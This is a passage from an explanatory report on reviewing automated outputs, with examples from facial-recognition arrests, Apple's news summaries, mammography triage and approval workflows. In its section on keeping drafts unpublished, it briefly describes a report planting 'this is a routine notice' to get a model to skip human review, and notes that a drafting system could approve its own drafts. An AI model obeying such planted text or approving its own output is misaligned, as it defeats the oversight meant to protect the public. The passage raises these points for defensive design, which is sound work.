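Other police forces have done the same. The Washington Post found 23 departments with records detailed enough to examine, and 15 of them had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules. The Post could not include departments with poor records or none, so the share across the country might be higher or lower. In the files, one officer called an unconfirmed result a "100% match", and another wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a thief.

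Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail after police near St. Louis ran a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The complaint against him stated only that he "has been identified". The victim, who had a brain injury and remembered little, first leaned towards another man's photo, but a detective steered him to Gatlin's. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

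Jason Vernau's case in Miami was different because the software correctly identified him in the bank's video. He had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500 on the same day that someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. Investigators went from identifying him in the video to concluding that he had committed the fraud, a mistake that a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented.

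In January 2025, the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, seven of them of Black people. By June 2026 the number was over a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that a woman sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million after US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. These cases do not give an error rate, because police rarely disclose their searches and nobody knows how many they run. Police also credit the technology with solving difficult cases, such as those from the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, where investigators also collected phone location data and social media posts.

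Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) lists the rules. Police may not hold a line-up on the basis of a match alone, and a match plus a line-up is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. Police may not tell witnesses that software picked anyone out, and witnesses must state how confident they are.

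One requirement deals directly with the lost information. Staff who run a search must fill in a form recording the quality of the image and how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up. In Williams's case, the form would have shown that the software had not returned his current licence photo. If anyone is charged, the form goes to the prosecutor, who can then see the reasons to doubt the result.

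Courts have begun to treat corroboration of a face recognition match as a constitutional requirement. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for cheque fraud after such a match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Florence police already had a policy that a match was only a lead, but almost two years before the ruling the Post had reported that they had arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration.

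### Apple's news summaries

Several people handled the police files, and any of them could have stopped the error. No one reviewed Apple's news summaries before readers saw them. Apple's feature used a language model to condense a phone's notifications, including news alerts, and displayed the result immediately. In December 2024, some iPhone users received a summary that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert appeared with the BBC's logo, so readers had good reason to think the BBC had reported it.

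Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, described another error, which the journalist Ken Schwencke had spotted. The summary of a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, read "Netanyahu arrested". The loss is of the same kind as in the register's charger report. A warrant makes an arrest possible, but the summary presented the arrest as having happened. Other summaries announced the winner of the world darts championship before the final had started, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025), and wrongly reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

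The BBC complained in December. In January Apple promised an update to make the role of AI clearer, but publishers and press groups replied that a label would not be enough. Apple then switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported, and put summaries for other apps in italics.

Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of its software in July 2025. Users now had to choose whether to turn them on, and each summary appeared in italics with a note that Apple Intelligence had written it, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). 9to5Mac reported that users saw a warning in red when they turned the feature on: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The changes make it much clearer who wrote the text,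 but they don't help a reader find the wrong summary because every summary has the same note. To check one, the reader has to open the article, which the summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

Willison concluded that nobody should let a language model write headlines without human review. Human review is practical for a newsroom with 50 stories a day. Apple's model ran on each user's phone and condensed whatever notifications were waiting there, so no editor could have read the summaries first. The remaining choices in such a system are to improve the model, show the original headline or leave the feature off.

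### Percentages, counts, ranges and words

When a person will review the output, the system has to show its uncertainty in a form the reviewer can use. For example, a draft warning may come from the group that scores 0.90, in which 21 of the 30 reports were serious. The simplest display is a percentage, 70%. It is compact and easy to compare with other drafts, but it does not show what it is a percentage of, or whether it is based on 30 past cases or 30,000.

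A count, "21 of the last 30 reports with this score were serious", answers both questions in only a few more words. It also makes the nine harmless reports easy to picture. A range shows how far off the small sample might be. By a standard method, the 95% Wilson interval, 21 out of 30 is compatible with a long-run rate between 52% and 83%. A reviewer may find that range frustratingly wide, but the register does not yet contain enough reports to support a narrower one.

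Words are the most natural format for a sentence and the least precise. Readers disagree about what "possible" or "a serious risk" means, and a writer can use such phrases to avoid being pinned down. Intelligence agencies have dealt with this by fixing the meanings in advance. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis across the US intelligence agencies, has the following scale in its 2015 version:

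| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a report from the register's higher group is "likely" to be serious, and the scorched duvet report, at 28%, is "unlikely" to be. The system flagged both. A reviewer who saw "unlikely" next to the duvet draft would approach it quite differently from one who saw "serious: yes".

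The directive also separates how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement, and forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. A sentence such as "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. The register has the same two quantities. The 70% is the likelihood, and the range expresses the strength of the evidence behind it.

A fixed scale works only if readers know it. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses a similar one. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood the panel's terms. People took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word. "Likely (55–80%)" is therefore a safer label than "likely" alone.

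### Sets of candidate answers and conformal prediction

When a question has several possible answers, a system can show all those that remain plausible. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, builds such a set so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. It works with any model that scores the possible answers, even a badly calibrated one.

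Suppose the register's classifier also sorts each incident by hazard: fire, electric shock, choking or cuts. It gives each hazard a probability, and the four add up to 1. The staff want a set of hazards that includes the true one at least 80% of the time.

They start with ten past reports that the classifier did not learn from and whose true hazard someone has established. For each one, they look up the probability that the classifier gave to the hazard that proved correct, and they sort the results:

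0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10

In the last case, the classifier gave the right answer only a 10% chance. To set a cut-off, the staff count down the list to position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past cases and α is the share of misses they will accept. Here that is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth number is 0.25, so from then on the system shows every hazard that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.25.

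For a new report, the classifier gives fire 0.55, electric shock 0.30, choking 0.10 and cuts 0.05, and the reviewer sees "fire or electric shock". For another report, the classifier gives fire 0.92, and the reviewer sees only "fire". The number of hazards listed shows how uncertain the classifier is, so the reviewer doesn't have to interpret a decimal.

This works if the new report comes from the same source as the ten old ones, because it is then equally likely to take any of the 11 places when all of them are sorted together. The set misses the true hazard only if the new report falls in one of the bottom two places, below the 0.25, which has a 2 in 11 chance. The set therefore contains the true hazard with a probability of 9 in 11, or about 82%, whether or not 0.55 really means 55%.

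Ten cases are enough to demonstrate the method but too few to rely on. The 82% is an average over all the groups of ten the staff might have picked, and an unlucky group could give a cut-off that does much worse. A stricter target also needs more cases. For 95%, the rule gives position 11 on a list of ten, so the system would have to show all four hazards every time. The staff would need at least 19 past cases before a 95% set could leave out any hazard.

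The guarantee is also an average over future reports, so it does not mean that the set "fire or electric shock" has an 82% chance of being right for this particular charger. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reports are about chargers and 100 are about toys. If the sets are right for 765 of the charger reports and 50 of the toy reports, they meet the target by being right 81.5% of the time overall, but they are right for only half of the toy reports. Staff can calculate a separate cut-off for toys if they have enough past toy reports. Like calibration, the guarantee no longer holds when new reports stop resembling the old ones.

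Detroit's 243 photos were also a set of candidates, but the set lacked these properties. The software returned a fixed number of photos regardless of image quality. No one had measured how often such a list included the right person when the image was this poor. A conformal set also requires the true answer to be among the possible answers, and the thief's photo may not have been in the database.

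### What readers do with a hedged answer

The largest body of evidence concerns language models that answer questions in full sentences. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read them. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers had calculated from its token probabilities.

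GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered questions from a multiple-choice exam, and a version of GPT-4o answered questions from a trivia quiz. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations as the models normally wrote them. They mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

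| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Very little of the useful information in the models' internal numbers about which answers were wrong reached readers. Some of the overconfidence may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, and people used to better answers would have guessed too high. The choice of questions does not explain the low AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

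In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones (medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5), though the extra length didn't help them spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". This is a reason to keep the register's drafts short.

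The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did, such as those where "I am not sure" came before an answer in which the model had little confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect appeared with all three models, but the evidence is weaker than a new experiment would have provided, because the researchers reused existing data and chose the cut-offs to give a good result.

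Matching the hedges to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Those answers agreed with the model's 82% of the time. The participants were not experts and could not look anything up. A register's reviewer can read the original report and call the customer, so a hedge may help the reviewer more.

### Whether hedging does more harm than good

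Many designers distrust hedges because readers learn to skip them, and they are right about fixed warnings. The bold capitals on Michigan's lead reports did not protect Williams, and Apple puts the same note on true and false summaries. If the register printed "this draft may contain errors" on all 84 drafts, the reviewer could not tell from the warning which ones to doubt. The hedges that influenced readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues varied from one answer to the next. However, each participant saw only 40 answers, so the experiments cannot rule out that someone who reads 84 drafts a day for a year might stop noticing even hedges that vary.

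A hedge may also make people reject answers that were right, and the same data offer some support for this. When participants overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested the overall effect of hedging in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). In their study, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect.

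So hedging can do more good than harm, depending on what the reader does next. If the register's reviewer rejected every draft marked "unlikely", the public would get 39 fewer false warnings a day but miss 15 real ones. Reviewers should treat "unlikely" as "check this before you publish it", and the draft should state what to check.

The number a hedge is based on matters too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A system that based its hedges on the model's raw confidence would therefore hedge too little on hard cases and too much on the easiest ones. The register can avoid this by using the results of its own past reports. Its draft about the charger could state that 15 of 54 similar reports proved serious and that the customer also mentioned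 a lamp. The reviewer would then know to ring the customer and ask where on the bed the lamp had been.

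## Choosing which outputs a person must review

An organisation can have a person review every output, or it can let the system settle some cases alone and hand the rest to a person, which engineers call *deferral*. The register does some of each, since a person reviews all 84 of the day's drafts but none of the 916 unflagged reports. If each review costs €10 in staff time, reviewing the drafts costs €840, while reading all 1,000 reports would cost €10,000.

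### Chow's rule

The classic rule for when a machine should hand a case to a person comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. If a smudged letter could be a "c" or an "e", such a machine can either guess or pass the letter to a clerk. Chow's rule chooses between the two by comparing the loss from guessing with the loss from asking.

Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral to the clerk cost c. If the machine's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing costs 1 − p on average. The machine should therefore withhold its answer when

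1 − p ≥ c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and defers in between. The machine does not need the exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes". The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests of language models work the same way, with a 90% target corresponding to c = 0.1.

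Later versions let the costs vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary by case, which would suit a register where some customers are harder to reach than others. In *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the machine defers when its expected loss reaches c. This rule works with any measure of loss, so missing a dangerous charger can count for more than a false alarm about a kettle.

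All these versions need accurate probability estimates. Chow assumed that the exact probabilities were available, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

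### Plotting error against coverage

An organisation that cannot yet put a price on errors can try several thresholds on past cases and see what each would have done. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides alone. Plotting the error rate among those cases against coverage gives a curve, and the register's figures supply three points on it:

| Cases the system decides alone | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
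|---|---|---|---|
| The 916 unflagged reports | 91.6% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Those, plus the 30 that score 0.90 | 94.6% | 13 | 1.4% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 52 | 5.2% |

A person who reviewed only the last 54 reports would see 39 of the 52 errors. If the scores did not help predict errors, the curve would be flat at about 5.2%, and the register would do just as well by picking cases for review at random.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used 99,489 past breast screening examinations from Norway, which software had scored from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. If radiologists had skipped every examination scored 5 or less, they would have read 55.4% fewer examinations and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found. If they had also skipped scores of 6 and 7, they would have read 70.8% fewer and missed 21 cancers. That second step would have spared them 15,297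 more examinations and missed six more cancers, or one for every 2,550 examinations skipped. Whoever sets the threshold should look at the rate for the added step, because the average over all skipped examinations (one in about 3,350) makes that step look safer than it is.

Such a curve applies only to one system and one set of cases. In an earlier study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 47% cut in workload would have excluded 7% of the examinations that showed cancer, a much worse trade-off than the Norwegian one.

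### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sends people the cases that are hardest for the model, even if they are just as hard for people. *Learning to defer*, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced under that name in 2018, takes the reviewer's ability into account. Developers need past cases with both the right answer and the reviewer's decision. Training penalizes the system for its own mistakes on the cases it decides, and for the reviewer's mistakes and time on the cases it defers. It adjusts the system's weights to reduce the total penalty, so the system learns to defer where the reviewer does better by enough to outweigh the penalty for their time.

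Suppose the register's model is wrong about 10% of charger reports and 30% of toy reports, while the reviewer is wrong about 2% and 29%. Chow's rule would send the toy reports to the reviewer first, because the model is less sure of them. But a reviewer who takes over 100 toy reports prevents only one error, compared with eight for 100 charger reports, so a system that has learned to defer would send the charger reports instead. The toy reports need information that neither the model nor the reviewer has, such as a laboratory test result.

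The method needs a lot of data about particular reviewers. If a reviewer who knows about chargers leaves, the system will keep sending outputs about chargers to a successor who may know more about toys.

### What a review is worth

Without a review, the average harm from a proposal is its probability of error multiplied by the harm an error does. Reviewers remove part of this harm. The part they remove is their *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that they reject or correct. If they never reject a correct proposal, a review pays when

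probability of error × catch rate × harm > cost of review

Dividing both sides by the catch rate and the harm gives the lowest probability of error at which a review is worth its cost:

probability of error > cost of review / (catch rate × harm)

Suppose a wrong output from the register does €2,000 of harm on average. If a review costs €10 and reviewers catch 75% of errors, the threshold is 10 / (0.75 × 2,000), or 0.67%. If they catch only 25%, the threshold rises to 2%. With perfect reviewers it would be 0.5%, which is the threshold under Chow's rule with c = 10 / 2,000.

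When reviewers miss many errors, their reviews achieve little, so it is rational to review less. But it is usually better to find out why they miss so much.

The register's draft warnings are far from these thresholds. About 30% of the drafts that score 0.90 are wrong, as are 72% of those that score 0.70. If software posted all 84 drafts without review, the 48 wrong ones would cause €96,000 of harm a day. Reviewers who catch 75% of the wrong drafts prevent €72,000 of that harm at a cost of €840.

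The case for reviewing the 916 unflagged reports is less clear. With an error rate of 0.44% and a 75% catch rate, reading one saves €6.55 on average and costs €10. Reading them becomes worthwhile if a missed hazard does more than about €3,050 of harm, and a charger that sets fire to a bedroom does far more. A register that expects such cases among its missed reports should have someone read all the unflagged reports or find a cheaper way to check them.

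The 0.67% threshold also depends on the assumption about correct drafts. If reviewers rejected 1% of them, and each rejection also did €2,000 of harm, the threshold would rise to about 2%.

### When the system states 0.5% and the truth is 5%

Suppose the register starts issuing a simpler kind of notice that repeats a recall the manufacturer has already announced. The system estimates a 0.5% chance that such a notice is wrong, but the true chance is 5%. Because the estimate is below the 0.67% threshold, the register publishes these notices without review.

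On the stated figure, a review would save €7.50 on average and cost €10. It would actually save €75, so the register loses an average of €65 each time it skips one. Over 100 notices, five are wrong and cause €10,000 of harm in total. Reviewing all 100 would reduce the expected total to €3,500, with €2,500 for errors the reviewers missed and €1,000 for their time. Even reviewers who caught only 25% of errors would save €25 a notice, which is more than the €10 cost of a review.

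If the system is instead underconfident, and gives 5% when the true figure is 0.5%, the register pays €10 for a review worth €7.50 and loses €2.50 each time. Overconfidence costs 26 times as much in this example, so an organisation that is unsure of its system's calibration should lean towards review.

Showing that errors are rare also requires checking many cases. Staff would have to check about 450 notices and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 0.67%.

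### The MASAI trial

The cost rule also applies to a second reviewer, who should read a proposal if catching the errors the first reviewer missed is worth the cost of another review. European breast screening programmes have long had two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could select the mammograms that need a second reading.

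Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also turn on marks showing where the program had found something suspicious. They were told to recall for further tests any woman whose risk was in the top 1%, unless the alarm was obviously false. The software failed for 342 women, whose examinations went back to standard reading.

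Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported how often screening found cancer at different AI scores among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. It found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, one in 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one in about 5,000 with a score of 7 or less. At the 50 examinations an hour that the researchers assume for a radiologist, each cancer found takes about 17 minutes of reading among examinations that score 10 and about 100 hours among those that score 7 or less.

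The results for the whole trial are in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The final paper covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

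| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a large randomised trial, radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers. The researchers did count 12% fewer, but Gommers and colleagues give a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did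 not show that the rate fell.

Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so the effect of AI support on either is unknown.

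The trial also tested two uses of AI at once, removing a reader and showing radiologists marks and scores. Removing a reader cannot by itself find more cancers, so the gain presumably came from the marks and scores. The radiologists did not simply follow the software, and despite their instructions, they recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk. Most of them were experienced, and all worked at one unit with one make of machine, so other hospitals may get different results.

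Every woman in MASAI had at least one radiologist read her mammogram. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial in which no one read the mammograms that the software rated low risk. The trial ran two methods in parallel on the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, a "low risk" rating counted as a normal result, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The second method cut the workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but it recalled 14.8% more women, which was too many to meet the trial's standard. Leaving the lowest-risk mammograms unread can therefore work in breast screening, but with more recalls.

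### Confident errors and stale thresholds

Selective review catches errors only in outputs the system marks as uncertain, so it misses errors made with high confidence. Such errors can be common even with good software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that emerged between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these harder cases would have had one reader instead of two.

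If an organisation reviews only the outputs it doubts, it will learn nothing about the rest unless someone checks a random sample of them.

A threshold can become unsuitable even if the system still ranks cases equally well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system, which ran silently alongside normal screening at 12 sites in London. The researchers had set its threshold with data from about 2016, and the test began in late 2023. In the first two weeks or so, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was 0.98 in both periods, but the threshold no longer suited the images, partly because hospitals had newer machines. After the researchers reset the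 threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

They noticed quickly because the system flagged too many women. Scores can also drift the other way and send fewer cases to a person, and staff may welcome the lighter workload without asking why. Kelly and colleagues monitored the recall rate because cancer outcomes take years to become known. The register could monitor the share of reports that its system flags, and investigate a fall from 84 a day as seriously as a rise.

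The label on a score can mislead too. Transpara's makers calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations in each of its ten groups, but in MASAI's interim data 7% landed in the top group and 21% in the bottom one. Some thresholds were never based much on harm. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of screening studies, describes a 2023 simulation in which the researchers chose a cut-off in advance to exclude about half of the examinations. A workload target is a reasonable place to start, but someone still has to work out what the excluded half contains.

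### When to review everything

A rule that a person must review every output before it goes out does not depend on the score, so a reviewer at least sees the confident errors. The rule is easy to state and enforce. It is the right one when an organisation has no measured error rate for its own cases, when a mistake is hard to undo, or when someone has promised the public that a person stands behind each item, as ProPublica has. For the register's warnings, the cost rule and the demand for accountability both favour reviewing every draft.

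The rule's weakness is that it requires a review but doesn't guarantee any time for it. One person working eight hours has almost six minutes for each of 84 drafts. With 840 drafts, they would have 34 seconds for each, too little to phone anyone or even read a long report. A register that kept its rule and its single reviewer would then be worse protected than one that checked the 84 riskiest drafts properly. A register in this position should hire more reviewers or publish fewer warnings. If it can do neither, selective review is the more honest choice.

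Selective review is justified when there are far more cases than people can read carefully, the harm from one error is limited and reversible, and recent checks on the organisation's own cases show that errors are rare among the cases it skips. The manufacturers' recall notices might qualify after 450 checks that find no errors. A person should still review any warning that accuses a company of selling a dangerous charger, however confident the system is, because the company can reasonably expect someone to have considered the evidence first.

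MASAI suggests a compromise for organisations that can afford to review everything once but not twice. The register could give every draft one reviewer and send some drafts to a second. Suppose the first reviewer catches 75% of the errors and the second catches only 25% of the rest, because those errors are harder to find. A second reading then saves about €48 for each draft that scored 0.90 and passed the first review, and about €197 for each that scored 0.70. Both savings exceed the €10 that a second reading costs, but a second reviewer with only an hour should spend it on the drafts that scored 0.70.

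## Keeping a proposal unpublished until someone approves it

Once the register has chosen which drafts a person must read, it has to keep them unpublished until that person approves them. It is safer to build the register so that the model cannot publish, whatever it writes, than to tell the model not to publish without approval. Giving the instruction is easier, but a language model treats it as more text from which to calculate its next words, and a long task or a cleverly worded complaint can outweigh it. As Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a warning in a prompt does not remove any of a system's actual powers.

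### Who can write where

The register can split the work among three programs, each with its own credentials:

| Program | Can read | Can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting system | Incident reports and published warnings | A holding area for drafts |
| Review page | Drafts and the reports behind them | The log of decisions |
| Publishing program | Drafts and the log of decisions | The public website |

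The drafting system has no password for the website, so the web server rejects any warning the system tries to post. The system has no access to the review page either, because it could then approve its own drafts.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a ready-made way to hold a proposal until someone approves it. The workflow stops at the approval step and issues a token, a code that identifies the paused task. An approval application receives the token and shows the proposal to a reviewer. When the reviewer decides, the application sends the token back with a message that lets the task continue or makes it fail. The application holds the credentials needed to send that message, so reviewers never handle them. The approval prompts that AI agents show programmers are a similar design on a smaller scale.

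If some outputs can skip review, as the manufacturers' recall notices might, a program has to decide which ones. AWS advises against leaving that decision to a language model that reads the same material as the drafting system. A customer, or a manufacturer posing as one, could get the model to skip the review by writing "this is a routine notice" in a report, a trick that is less likely to work on fixed rules.

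Staff should test the permissions with the drafting system's own account, because a diagram of the design may be out of date. Jarmak recommends trying the forbidden operation and counting the test as passed only if the server refuses it, the authorised account can still perform it, and neither account can perform neighbouring operations.

### A proposal's states and its record

At any moment, each draft is in one of seven states:

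| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The system has saved it in the holding area | Under review, expired |
| Under review | A reviewer has it | Approved, edited, rejected, expired |
| Edited | Someone has changed it, which creates a new version | Under review |
| Approved | A reviewer has accepted this exact version | Published, edited, expired |
| Rejected | A reviewer has refused it | A person writes a new warning, or the case closes |
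| Expired | Time ran out before a decision or before publication | A new draft, if the hazard still matters |
| Published | The warning is on the website | A correction or withdrawal, as a new proposal |

A proposal can move to "published" only from "approved". The publishing program has to enforce this itself, because someone in a hurry will eventually break a rule that exists only in the staff handbook.

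Each draft also needs a record from which a colleague could later work out what the reviewer approved and why. For the charger and the scorched duvet, it might contain:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact content | Full text, product, model number, photo | Proves what the reviewer approved |
| Sources | The customer's report and notes of a phone call | Lets someone check each claim |
| Score | 0.70; 15 of 54 similar reports proved serious | Preserves the doubt |
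| Model version | Classifier, language model and instructions used | Helps find other drafts with the same fault |
| Reviewer and times | Name, time of notification, time of decision | Identifies who decided and shows how long it took |
| Decision and reason | "Edited: customer says a lamp was on the bed" | Explains the change to the maker or a later reviewer |

The system should save the draft and its supporting material before it notifies the reviewer, as AWS also advises. If the review page fetched the customer's report each time someone opened it, a later correction to the report would make it look as though the reviewer had ignored evidence that did not exist at the time of the review.

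### Approving one exact text

Suppose a reviewer approves the sentence "A customer reported that this charger may have scorched a duvet." A program that shortens long sentences then changes it to "This charger scorched a duvet." The website now shows a sentence that nobody approved, although the log still records the reviewer's approval of the original.

The register can prevent this with a fingerprint of the content. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, makes this fingerprint by turning a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, and moving one comma produces a completely different string. Cryptographers designed such functions so that nobody could feasibly write a second text that produces the same string. When the reviewer clicks "approve", the review page stores the draft's fingerprint with the decision. Just before posting,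 the publishing program calculates the fingerprint of the text it is about to post and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the program posts nothing and sends the draft back for review.

The fingerprint must cover everything the approval depends on, including the photo, the model number and the place of publication. If it covered only the wording, a mistake in the database could attach an approved warning to the wrong charger, and the comparison would still succeed.

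Even small changes should need fresh approval. Exempting them would require a program to judge which changes are small, and deleting "not" removes only three letters but can reverse a sentence's meaning. If the review page highlights the difference, the reviewer can approve a spelling correction in a few seconds. When reviewers edit a draft themselves, the page should save a new version and record their approval of it. EU law also has a rule about changes that AI makes after a person has signed off.

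Programmers have worked like this for years, keeping the official version of a project on a "main branch". A person or an AI agent changes a copy and then opens a pull request, which displays the differences line by line. On services such as GitHub, a project's owners can protect the main branch so the server accepts a change only after a set number of people have approved it and the automatic tests have passed. Git, the underlying software, identifies every saved version by a fingerprint of its contents. Owners can also cancel earlier approvals whenever someone adds to a pull request. Otherwise, a programmer could get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one. Administrators may still be able to bypass the protection unless the owners prevent that too.

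Jarmak runs a personal website this way. An agent's work arrives as a diff, a line-by-line list of changes, and the agent cannot write to the live database or publish a page. Jarmak adds that a diff that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has checked.

### When nobody answers, and when the program crashes

If nobody reviews the charger draft before its deadline, the draft should expire unpublished. Otherwise the register would publish any draft that nobody rejected in time, instead of only those someone approved. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, and blocking the operation if they don't respond either. Software failures should also block publication, so if the publishing program cannot reach the log of decisions, it should post nothing. Engineers call this failing closed, and they call publishing anyway failing open.

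Approvals also need a time limit. If a reviewer approves the warning on Friday and the website is down until Tuesday, the fingerprint will still match, but by then a laboratory may have cleared the charger. Someone has to look at expired drafts, because they may concern a real fire hazard.

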